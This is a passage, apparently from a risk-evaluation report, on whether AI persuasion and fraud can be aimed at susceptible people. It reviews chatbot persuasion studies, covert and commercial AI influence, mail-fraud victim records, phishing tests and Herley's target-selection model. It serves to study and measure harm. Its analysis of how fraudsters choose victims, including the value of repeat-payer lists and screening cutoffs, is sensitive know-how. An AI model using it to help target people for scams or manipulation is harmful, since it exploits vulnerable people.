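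Velez and colleagues found another score that predicted the wrong thing, in this case how often people would encounter persuasion rather than how much it would change their opinions. Their chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to argue. Participants in the top third of predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further than those of the bottom third.

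A score can also predict what people will do without predicting how much a persuasion attempt changes their behaviour. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examines this problem in social programmes, which often help the people at highest risk on the assumption that they benefit most. That assumption needs testing because, with a fixed budget, programmes differ only in their effect on the people they treat. Similarly, someone who gives to every charity that asks would probably have donated without being persuaded by an AI system. Selecting such people raises the donation rate but leaves the AI's effect unchanged or reduces it.

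Some persuaders don't select their targets. When a message costs almost nothing to send, as with spam, they have little reason to leave anyone out. If the sender reaches the whole population, *q* is 1 and the gap disappears. The total harm is then the average effect multiplied by the number of recipients, provided the test's participants resemble the recipients. This applies only to the message itself, because the people who reply have selected themselves and the average no longer describes them.

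Other persuaders select for something besides susceptibility. Herley points out that wealth alone does not make someone a viable target, since everybody knows who the richest people are, but attacking them does not reliably make money. If wealth had a correlation of −0.1 with susceptibility in the bell-curve example, the richest 1% would move by 1.9 points on average, so the test's average of 3 points would overstate the effect on them. They might still lose more money, because each success would be worth more. The covariance identity works for any outcome, so an evaluation concerned with financial harm should apply it to the money people lose rather than the change in their opinions. A persuader may also select for access, as the AI agent in AISI's hacking test seems to have done when it chose a software maintainer.

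Elections depend on totals, so a small group of very susceptible people is less useful to a persuader. Moving the most susceptible 1% of voters by 6.2 points shifts the average across all voters by 0.06 points, while reaching everyone shifts it by 3 points. The average effect is the right figure for a persuader who can reach the whole electorate, but Velez and colleagues argue that a test on recruited participants can still overestimate it. In their experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, the kind most studies use, moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

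Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Adjusting for how many people heard the chatbot argue its assigned side roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues caution that even an effect of 0.034 standard deviations could matter in a close election.

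## How much do AI persuasion effects differ from person to person?

Research on political persuasion suggests that people respond nearly equally to the same message, in which case a persuader gains little by choosing whom to target. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from 23 survey experiments that people in different groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. For example, an argument for more immigration moves both Republicans and Democrats slightly towards supporting it, though the two groups may start far apart. The usual effect of an opinion piece or video advertisement is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a third and a half of that effect remains ten days later.

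Other experiments have produced similar results. In 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) found no subgroup that moved away from the message, whether defined by demographics, prior attitudes or both. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck drew on 59 experiments and found that political advertisements had small effects regardless of who sent or received the advertisements.

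An experiment on tax policy shows what "about the same amount" means in practice. Coppock and two colleagues had some people read an article by Senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat income tax, then asked them and a control group how strongly they supported the tax, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats.

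Coppock counts these effects as similar because every group moved in the same direction and the gaps are small in political terms. But on Mechanical Turk, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, a gap that chance would not easily produce. Even this gap would be of limited use to a persuader. In a population split evenly between the parties, the average shift would be 0.84 points, and targeting only Republicans would make the average shift among those targeted about 1.35 times as large.

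In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, language models and human persuaders differed in persuasiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations. If the models also persuade by similar means, their effects may vary as little from person to person as those of human persuaders. Sampling error didn't account for about 76% of the variation in the meta-analysis's estimates, but that variation is between studies, which used different models, topics and formats, so it doesn't show whether people within a study responded differently.

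The finding that persuasion effects are similar across groups is of limited use for target selection because it compares averages, and groups can have equal averages even when the people in them differ enormously. If 20 of 500 Republicans and 20 of 500 Democrats moved 50 points and nobody else moved, both parties would show an average shift of two points. Knowing people's party would not help a persuader choose targets, but a persuader who could recognise those 40 people by some other trait would get 25 times the average shift by targeting them.

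The finding also covers only facts and arguments. Coppock excludes messages about which groups support a position, because these can push people in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Evidence about policy arguments may therefore not apply to fraud, which often depends on who the sender appears to be, such as a bank official or a lover.

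### What personalisation studies measure

Most studies of personalised AI persuasion test tailoring rather than target selection. In these studies, the model adapts its arguments to a person's existing opinions or demographic details. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), was published in *Science* and had about 77,000 participants. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a review of this research, reports that personalising the AI's messages added little.

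Other researchers did find gains from personalisation. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to people's personalities or values could outperform generic ones. In Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 received demographic information about its debate opponents and persuaded them more successfully than human debaters did. The advantage held for weak and moderate opinions but not for strong ones. Only one of the twelve estimates in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues involved personalisation, and it came from the Salvi study, so pooling the results cannot settle the disagreement.

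An apparent gain from personalisation can also disappear when it is compared with no personalisation. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant received personalised answers. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when a fourth experiment added a group that received no personalisation, the difference between the groups was not significant.

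In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Experts recommended a budget, and then an AI assistant argued against it. For some participants, the assistant explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was also warm, with praise and emojis. The version with neither feature was the most persuasive.

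AI can also tailor persuasion to a person's momentary state. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot data on its partner's heart rate and pupil size during some conversations. In those conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. The study had only 24 participants, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

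In all these experiments, the researchers decided who talked to the AI, so none tested target selection. Researchers who have collected profiles could often use their existing data to check whether personal details predict susceptibility, by measuring how the untailored AI's effect varies with each detail.

### Which traits predict a larger effect?

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this kind of analysis for conspiracy beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against it, while a control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. In the second of two experiments, confidence fell by 14.6 points after the debunking conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group, so the average effect was about 13 points.

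The table shows how the effect varied with participants' traits. A positive number means that people with more of the trait, or in the first group named, changed their minds more.

| Trait | Difference in the effect, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI, per step on a seven-step scale | 2.13 (1.29 to 2.98) |
| Open-minded thinking, per standard deviation | 3.73 (0.96 to 6.51) |
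| Women compared with men | 8.34 (2.76 to 13.93) |
| Finding earlier counterarguments weak, per standard deviation | −3.51 (−6.39 to −0.64) |
| Education, per standard deviation | −2.60 (−5.27 to 0.07) |
| Age, per standard deviation | −0.39 (−3.25 to 2.47) |
| Religiosity, per standard deviation | −0.94 (−3.92 to 2.04) |
| Republicans compared with Democrats | −4.52 (−10.22 to 1.18) |
| Friends and family share the belief, per standard deviation | −1.81 (−4.84 to 1.21) |

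Trust in AI is the best-supported predictor of how much AI persuades someone, because the estimate pools three experiments with 2,594 people. But people one standard deviation below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points, so a persuader who avoided them would pass up targets who were nearly as persuadable.

Open-minded thinking would make a somewhat better screening score. In an earlier experiment, the effect was about 16 points for a person of average open-mindedness. If the trait follows a bell curve and the relationship is linear, the most open-minded 1% would move by about 26 points, a lift of 1.6. However, participants filled in the open-mindedness questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds could have affected their answers.

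Women changed their minds much more than men in this experiment, but not in the other three that Costello and colleagues examined, so the largest number in the table is probably the least useful. They ran all these comparisons after seeing the data, and searching through many traits often turns up a difference that doesn't recur.

Traits can also predict persuasion in one setting and resistance in another. Jones and colleagues found that the link between their susceptibility questionnaire and persuasion came mainly from need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking. People one standard deviation lower on it were persuaded 3.9 percentage points more often. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, more open-minded thinkers were more likely to change their minds. This may be because the AI had good evidence in the conspiracy experiments but often argued for wrong answers in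 Jones and colleagues' reasoning experiments. A screening score developed on honest persuasion could therefore misidentify who is vulnerable to a scam.

The evidence does not suggest that older people are more easily persuaded. Age made no significant difference in the conspiracy experiment. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that older participants' trust dropped more when they saw misleading explanations from an AI system, which suggests that susceptibility to them falls with age. However, this result is about trust rather than changes in belief or behaviour.

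Familiarity with AI does not predict persuasion any more clearly. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that neither AI literacy nor trust in AI predicted how persuaded people were. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher followed the assistant's advice more often, though they did not trust it more. None of these results cover loneliness, an obvious candidate for predicting who is vulnerable to romance fraud.

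### Does susceptibility belong to the person or the situation?

Traits may predict persuasion poorly because susceptibility changes with the situation. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) argue that vulnerability to manipulation is not necessarily a fixed trait. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with AI responses that were either neutral or used a manipulative appeal, for example to authority, urgency or popular opinion. Appeals to authority had the strongest effect.

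This is evidence that wording matters, but people may still differ consistently in how easily they are persuaded. The comparison averages over participants, so it can't show whether the same few people yielded to every kind of appeal. If they did, a persuader could identify them in advance.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer clearer evidence that susceptibility varies within a person. Among participants who had first answered a question correctly, the AI's estimated success rate was 82% for those who were 50% confident and 60% for those who were 90% confident. Because most people are more confident in some answers than in others, the same person may be easier to persuade on one question than on another.

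Repeated conversations could separate stable differences in susceptibility from passing ones. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each talked to one AI model about one topic once a week for four weeks. Before each session they answered questions about their personality, need for cognition and trust in language models, and afterwards they reported how much their opinion had changed. If the same people report large changes every week, susceptibility is at least partly stable.

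These data are a limited guide to persuasion because the study had no control group and the researchers told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments, not to argue for a fixed position. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 remained, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

### Attitudes and actions

A fraudster needs people to act, and the people whose opinions change most may not be the ones who act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment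 and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. With so few versions to compare, however, these results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. They also compare versions of the AI, not people, so they don't show whether the participants who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

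The effect on attitudes was concentrated among participants who did not already support the petition, and the effect on signing among those who did. The researchers measured support before the conversation, so a persuader could have used it to choose whom to target. But a persuader who wanted signatures and relied on the attitude data would have chosen the wrong group.

A simple model shows why equal changes in attitude can produce very unequal changes in behaviour. Suppose people's willingness to send money follows a bell curve, and each person pays if their willingness passes a threshold. A conversation raises everyone's willingness by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is typical of the effects Coppock reports. About 5 more people in 10,000 will then pay in a group whose average willingness started three standard deviations below the threshold, compared with about 60 more in a group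 that started two below.

The conversation moved both groups equally, but it produced more than eleven times as many extra payments in one group as in the other. Coppock also notes that effects on a measured outcome can differ between groups even when the effects on the underlying attitude are equal. So even if people respond almost identically to political arguments, a fraudster could still gain a great deal by choosing whom to approach.

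Shopping experiments resemble fraud more closely because participants make real choices, but influencing a choice is not the same as getting someone to pay. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted those titles, compared with 22.4% when a search engine only ranked them higher.

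Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the conditions. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people chose, but it did not make them detectably more willing to give up a dollar for it. A fraudster has to get people to give up money, usually much more than a dollar, which is harder than influencing which book they choose.

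### How much can a null result rule out?

A study large enough to measure an average effect is often too small to measure how that effect differs between people. If researchers split their participants into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many people. In the second conspiracy experiment, the margin of error was about 3.4 points for the average effect and 5.7 points for the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

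The null result for age in that experiment still limits how useful age could be for targeting. The estimate is compatible with an effect that grows by up to 2.47 points per standard deviation of age. Participants were 41 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 years. On the steepest slope within the interval, an 80-year-old would move about 7 points more than the average participant, a lift of only 1.5. If the relationship is roughly linear, choosing targets by age alone would have helped a persuader little in that setting.

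That conclusion applies to the kind of people who took part. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of 56 younger adults had used a language model before, but only 9 of 74 older adults had. Older people who sign up for online studies of AI are probably unusual for their age, so a study that finds no age difference among them could miss one in the wider population. Google DeepMind's experiments also found differences between countries, which is another reason not to assume that results from one group apply to another.

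Null results are weakest as evidence when the outcome is rare. In the fraud example from the previous section, one person in 1,000 pays in half of all attempts and everyone else pays in one attempt in 10,000. Suppose all the highly susceptible people are in the older half of the population. Older people would then pay in 0.11% of attempts and younger people in 0.01%. That is an elevenfold difference, but a study would have to approach about 19,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

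Even a study of that size would identify only a crude screening score. Approaching only the older half would give a lift of 1.8, and the vast majority of them would still not pay. Learning what distinguishes the few who do requires data on many people who have paid, and records of fraud victims are a more practical source than experiments on volunteers.

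## How concentrated is fraud among repeat victims?

Mail-fraud operations get most of their money from a small group of people who pay repeatedly. The best evidence comes from customer databases that the US Postal Inspection Service seized from four American operations. Two sold fake psychic readings, and the other two told people they had won a lottery or sweepstake and had to pay a fee to collect the prize. The databases show who paid, when and how much.

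Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, linked the four databases and found 1,383,755 victims in the United States, who sent 11,870,085 payments worth $347 million between 1999 and 2018. Most earlier research relied on asking people whether they had been defrauded, but many victims forget, feel ashamed or never realise it happened. The databases avoid this problem because the fraudsters logged the payments themselves.

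### How much of the money came from repeat victims

In *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat Mail Fraud* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025), about 62% of the victims paid more than once, and 8.8% were "chronic victims" who paid more than 20 times. The table shows how losses varied with the number of payments. Its middle row is the total minus the other groups.

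| Number of payments | Share of victims | Average loss per person | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | about $160 | 35% |
| More than 20 | 8.8% | $1,771 | 62% |
| All victims | 100% | $251 | 100% |

These figures are consistent. The $347 million total works out to $251 for each of the 1,383,755 victims. About 121,800 of them (8.8%) were chronic victims, and at $1,771 each they lost about $216 million, or 62% of the total.

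Chronic victims lost seven times the average because they paid more often. They made 59 payments each, at about $30 a payment, close to the $29 average across all victims. Payments in response to lottery and sweepstake letters hardly grew, from $24 the first time to $25 after the twentieth. In the psychic scams, the average payment rose from $20 to $32 the second time and then levelled off at about $37.

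Chance explains almost none of this pattern. If every victim had the same expected number of payments, and each payment were independent of the last, only about one in 4,000 would have paid more than 20 times, but about one in 11 did. Either victims differed from one another or paying once made them more likely to pay again.

Langton and colleagues estimate that their record-linking software missed at least 2.9% of true matches and wrongly merged different people in 0.4% of cases, so their figures slightly understate repetition. They also left out 2.8 million payments, worth $49 million in total, to one of the lottery operations because they could not match them to a name.

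### Everyone in the records had already paid

The databases contain only people who sent money at least once, so the finding that 62% paid again applies to victims, not to everyone who received a letter. Without records of the recipients who never paid, researchers can't calculate how often a letter succeeded, or the lift from sending letters to one group instead of another.

Chronic victims are very rare among adults. The Postal Inspection Service estimates that 3% of American adults, or 7.5 million people, have mailed money to a mass-marketing fraud, which implies an adult population of 250 million. The chronic victims in the four databases are about one in 2,000 American adults, so most random samples of 1,000 adults would include none of them. Other operations had chronic victims too, so the true number of chronic victims is higher.

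Comparing victims only with each other can also hide why people become victims. Suppose loneliness makes people much more likely to send a first payment but has no effect on later ones. Lonely people would then be more common among victims than among other people, but chronic victims would be no lonelier than those who paid once. An analyst with only the fraudsters' records would wrongly conclude that loneliness did not matter.

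The same limit applies to the results on age, which cover the 960,295 victims whose birth dates are known. People in their 80s were 15% of these victims but made 27% of the payments and suffered 30% of the losses, so they lost about twice the average. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) reports that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, while those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely.

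The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) calls it "a definitive conclusion" that older victims paid more often and lost more. This fairly describes who lost money, but it does not establish that older people are easier to persuade because, as the institute acknowledges, nobody knows how many letters each age group received. If people in their 80s received twice as many letters as others, they could lose twice as much while responding to each letter at the same rate. The age results also leave out people who paid only the lottery and sweepstake operations, because only the psychic operations collected birth dates.

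### A survey of people known to have paid

To learn about victims' circumstances, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors on the Frequency of Fraud*, surveyed households that had recently mailed money to fraudsters. Between July 2021 and January 2023, postal inspectors intercepted envelopes on their way to addresses that fraudsters use and collected 16,903 usable return addresses. These belonged to only 2,857 households, an average of about six envelopes each.

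About 2,000 of those households, or 70%, also appeared in the four seized databases, which came from operations that had all closed by 2018. Many households therefore kept sending money to new fraudsters after the old ones had gone. The 70% rate may not be typical of all mail-fraud victims, because Langton and colleagues found a substantially different rate of repetition in a later batch of intercepted addresses.

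That batch brought the survey to 4,081 addresses, and 934 people responded. DeLiema and colleagues analysed 823 respondents aged 60 or over, who reported an average of 7.6 incidents of fraud in the previous year. The questions covered five types of fraud: fake prizes, products, investments and charities, and people posing as a relative, friend or romantic partner. The true average could be higher, because the researchers counted "10 or more times" as 10.

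More than a third of respondents (34.6%) reported no incidents, even though inspectors had intercepted a payment from every household. Some may have felt ashamed, forgotten or not realised that they had dealt with a fraudster. Others may have been telling the truth, because the researchers had addresses without names and the person who answered was not necessarily the person who paid. Some of the payments were also more than a year old when the survey went out. The result shows how easily a survey can miss victims, but it does not measure how many victims deny being defrauded.

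Each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more reported fraud incidents, so the loneliest respondents reported about twice as many as the least lonely. People who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more incidents than those who could. Buying lottery tickets, entering sweepstakes and being willing to take financial risks were also associated with more incidents. Age had no significant association with the number of incidents, and neither did living with others or seeing friends and family often.

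Together, the measured traits explained 23% of the variation in how much fraud people reported. The traits are only correlated with fraud, and the direction of cause is unclear. Langton and colleagues found that long-term repeat victims lacked companionship more often than new victims did, but they note that repeated fraud could itself isolate people.

### Why do the same people keep paying?

Some people may be much more likely than others to pay whenever a fraudster asks, even before their first fraud. Alternatively, the first fraud may raise a person's risk. Someone who has paid once may now believe in the prize, or may receive far more letters because fraud operations sell each other lists of people who pay.

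These explanations can produce identical records. Suppose a fraudster sends two letters to each of 1,000 people. In one version, 100 people each have a 50% chance of paying whenever they get a letter, and the rest never pay. Fifty people pay after the first letter. After the second, 25 of those 50 pay, as do 25 of the 950 who did not pay the first time.

In the other version, everyone starts with the same 5% chance of paying, so the first letter again brings in 50 payments. Paying raises a person's chance of paying again to 50%, while ignoring the letter lowers it to 2.6%. The second letter again brings in 25 payments from previous payers and 25 from everyone else, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by counting payments.

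If people differ in susceptibility from the start, a fraudster who could recognise the 100 susceptible people would succeed with half of them on the first letter, ten times the average rate. If the first fraud makes people more susceptible, no trait could identify good targets before anyone has paid. A list of previous payers would be equally valuable in both cases, because half of them would pay again.

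If paying once leads only to more letters, repeat victims may be no more susceptible to each letter than anyone else. Selecting them would then gain a fraudster nothing per attempt. Some evidence suggests that the number of letters depends on payment. Langton and colleagues interviewed three victims and two adult children of victims. Victims who had stopped paying recalled that the letters soon tailed off, and one said that a fraudster gave up after one or two letters went unanswered.

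### Did victims start paying faster?

Victims made their second payment an average of 201 days after their first, but after 20 payments the average gap was 20 days. This might seem to show that each fraud makes the next more likely.

However, the average could fall this way even if nobody sped up. Everyone who paid at least twice contributes to the first gap, but only chronic victims contribute to the gaps after the twentieth payment. Suppose nine in ten repeat victims pay just twice, 221 days apart, and the tenth pays every 20 days for years. The first gap would average 201 days and later gaps would average 20 days.

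The mix of scams could also contribute. The average gap was 36 days in the lottery and sweepstake scams and 94 days in the psychic ones, which Langton and colleagues suggest may reflect how often each operation sent letters. To find out whether victims sped up, researchers would need to compare each person's early and late gaps and account for how many letters they received.

### Can warnings stop people from paying again?

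A randomised trial offers better evidence that a person's risk can change. Langton and colleagues divided 2,253 households that had recently paid a mail fraud into three groups. One group received a warning letter from the Postal Inspection Service, another received the letter followed by four more mailings about fraud, and the control group received neither. Inspectors then watched for new payments over four months.

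In the control group, 28.6% of households paid again, compared with 26.2% of those sent one letter and 23.5% of those sent all five mailings. The difference between the control group and the one-letter group could be due to chance. The full set of mailings therefore reduced the risk by about 18%. Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, put the reduction at 22%.

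Susceptibility to mail fraud is therefore not completely fixed, but about four fifths of the risk remained after repeated official warnings. The trial cannot show whether the first fraud raised the risk, since a warning could help whether or not it did.

In the trial, a household's payment history also predicted whether it would pay again. Across all three groups, 29% of households with more than one known payment paid again within four months, compared with 7% of households with only one. However, the households with more payments may also have received more letters.

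### Repeat clickers in workplace phishing tests

Phishing tests come closer to separating stable differences between people from the effects of a first mistake. In these tests, an employer sends its staff fake scam emails and records who clicks the link. Because the employer controls the emails, employees who click on one are not then sent many more.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 such tests at an American university between 2016 and 2020, involving 19,341 employees. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. The gap was 11.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between the emails.

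The researchers then estimated how much of the gap the earlier click had caused. One method, which uses each employee's record to adjust for stable differences between people, gave an estimate of 1.4 points. Their preferred method, which also adjusts for how earlier clicks and training affect later behaviour, gave 7.1 points. They regard these as plausible lower and upper limits.

Hydari and colleagues' study is good evidence that repeat clicking reflects both stable differences between employees and the effect of an earlier click, but it doesn't settle which is larger. The earlier click accounts for about 12% of the gap at the lower limit and 61% at their preferred estimate. Their conclusion that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are therefore holds at the lower limit but not at their preferred estimate.

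The effect of an earlier click also depended on how similar the next email was. Using their preferred method, the researchers estimated an effect of about 4 points when the two emails shared no persuasive tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11 points when they used exactly the same ones. Mail-fraud victims seem to be selective too, since only 10% of those in the seized databases paid both a psychic operation and a lottery or sweepstake operation.

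Losing money to fraud could change people more than clicking on a phishing test does. The employees who clicked lost nothing and immediately saw a training page, so the study measures the combined effect of the click and the training. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster may have more reason to keep believing the fraudster's story.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month study in which 14,733 employees could each receive up to eight test phishing emails. A small number fell for several, but 32% clicked on at least one link or attachment. If an attacker needs only one employee to click, sending more emails may work about as well as finding the most susceptible people.

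### How well can traits predict who will lose money?

If some people are more susceptible to fraud from the start, it might be possible to recognise them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization*, using a Chinese survey of 36,202 households. They gave a machine-learning model 150 pieces of information about each household, including age, education, income, spending and attitudes to risk. About 59% of the households had encountered an attempted fraud in the past year, and 6% of those had lost money.

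A standard measure of such predictions is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen victim a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model predicted which households would encounter fraud with an AUC of 0.675. Among those that did, the AUC for predicting who would lose money was only 0.577.

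A model with an AUC of 0.577 would not help a fraudster much. If the scores of victims and non-victims follow bell curves of equal width, a fraudster who approached only the highest-scoring 10% of households would raise the success rate from 6% to about 9%. Approaching only the top 1% would raise it to about 12%.

Better data might improve on this result. The survey included few psychological questions, which Xu and colleagues think would help, and it combined many kinds of fraud, whose victims may have little in common. *Who Is Next?* (Kadoya, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 11,218 people in Japan. Victims of fake bills were more often male and married, while victims of fake refunds were older and had more assets but lower incomes. Lonely people were more likely to be victims of all three types of fraud studied. But this second survey also counted as victims people who encountered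 a fraud but lost no money, so some of these traits may predict who gets approached rather than who is deceived.

A field test can avoid this confusion by approaching everyone the same way. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of 86, on behalf of an invented government agency. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know the calls and letters were part of an experiment. A caller warned them of suspicious activity affecting their retirement benefits and asked for personal information.

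Most people (68.5%) never answered or called back, and 15.1% spoke to the caller but were suspicious. The remaining 16.4% went along with the approach, and about three quarters of them gave personal information. Almost nobody would have given a stranger this information unasked, so these rates are close to the effect of the approach.

People who went along with the caller had scored lower on a questionnaire about scam awareness. Based on the reported averages, and again assuming bell curves, its AUC for predicting who complied would be about 0.63. Those who complied also knew less about finance than those who were suspicious. Age, education, income, trust and loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups.

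The result for loneliness seems to contradict the survey of mail-fraud victims, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues recorded how people responded to a single approach about a benefits account, while DeLiema and colleagues counted incidents over a year, including scams that offer affection. Lonely people may be more susceptible to those scams, or they may encounter more of them. Fraud could also cause loneliness, and a survey taken afterwards would not show which came first.

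People's own reports of past fraud also didn't help predict who would comply. In the Chicago experiment, 7% of those who complied said they had been victims before, compared with 13% of those who were suspicious, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had only 56 self-reported victims, and many known victims of mail fraud report none, so this result is weak evidence about the predictive value of actual payments.

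Records of actual payments are much more informative. The Postal Inspection Service estimates that 60% to 70% of people who pay one mail fraud go on to pay another, while only 3% of all adults have ever paid one. Part of this roughly twentyfold difference arises because people who pay receive more letters. Still, none of the traits in these studies shows a difference nearly as large, and a fraudster with a list of previous payers can target them without knowing anything else about them.

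## How does a fraudster decide whom to pursue?

A fraudster who has no list of previous payers must guess who will pay, and every wrong guess wastes time. Herley points out that radar operators and doctors have a similar problem, because a stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. He uses a 2012 model to work out how strict a fraudster should be to make the most money. The model also implies that many people who would pay if approached are not worth looking for.

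### When does it pay to pursue everyone?

The model has *N* people. A share *d* of them, the density, are viable targets, and pursuing a viable target always brings a net profit of *G*. Pursuing anyone else brings in nothing and costs *C*, mainly in the fraudster's time.

The fraudster pursues some fraction of the viable targets, called the true positive rate (*tp*), and some fraction of everyone else, called the false positive rate (*fp*). There are *dN* viable targets and (1 − *d*)*N* other people, so the expected return is:

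(*d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*) · *N*

For a fraudster who pursues everyone, *tp* and *fp* are both 1. The return is then positive only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people are viable, pursuing everyone pays only if each success brings in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Pursuing a random half of the population doesn't help, because it halves both gains and losses. If failures cost nothing, pursuing everyone pays as long as anyone is viable, and spammers are close to this position.

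### How does a screening score change the decision?

A fraudster who would lose money by pursuing everyone may still profit from the most promising people. Suppose that a screening score averages 0 among non-viable people and 1.81 among viable ones, and that in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap, so any cutoff lets in some non-viable people and leaves out some viable ones:

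| Pursue everyone who scores above | Share of viable targets pursued (*tp*) | Share of non-viable people pursued (*fp*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 43% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 79% | 16% |
| 0 | 97% | 50% |

Plotting *tp* against *fp* for every possible cutoff gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the fraudster pursues nobody, and ends at the top right, where they pursue everybody. A useless score gives a straight diagonal line, and a better score bends the line towards the top left. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

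In Herley's main example, the AUC is 0.9, which means a random viable person outscores a random non-viable one 90% of the time. His paper gives the average score of viable people as 1.18, apparently a misprint for 1.81, since 1.18 would give an AUC of about 0.8.

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Lowering the cutoff from 3 to 2 adds 31% of the viable targets and 2% of the non-viable people, a slope of about 14. Lowering it from 1 to 0 adds 17% of the viable targets and 34% of the non-viable people, a slope of 0.5.

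To find the best cutoff, imagine lowering it slightly, so that *tp* rises by Δ*tp* and *fp* by Δ*fp*. The change adds *d* · Δ*tp* · *G* in profit per head of population and (1 − *d*) · Δ*fp* · *C* in losses. It is worth making as long as the profit exceeds the losses. Because the slope Δ*tp*/Δ*fp* keeps falling, the fraudster should stop at the point where:

slope = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) · (*C* / *G*)

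The fraudster should pursue anyone whose chance of being viable, given their score, is above *C* / (*G* + *C*). The same fraction determines whether pursuing everyone is profitable, but here it applies to each person separately.

### What happens when viable targets are rare?

Suppose a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure. Anyone with more than a 10% chance of being viable is then worth pursuing. If the density of viable targets is 1 in 10, the formula gives a slope of 1. At that point on the curve, the fraudster pursues 81.8% of viable targets and 18.2% of other people. If the density is 1 in 100, the slope is 11, and the shares fall to 34% and 1.3%.

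The table applies these rates to 100,000 people, with a cost of $10 for each failure and a profit of $90 for each success.

| | Density 1 in 10 | Density 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Viable targets pursued | 8,180 | 340 |
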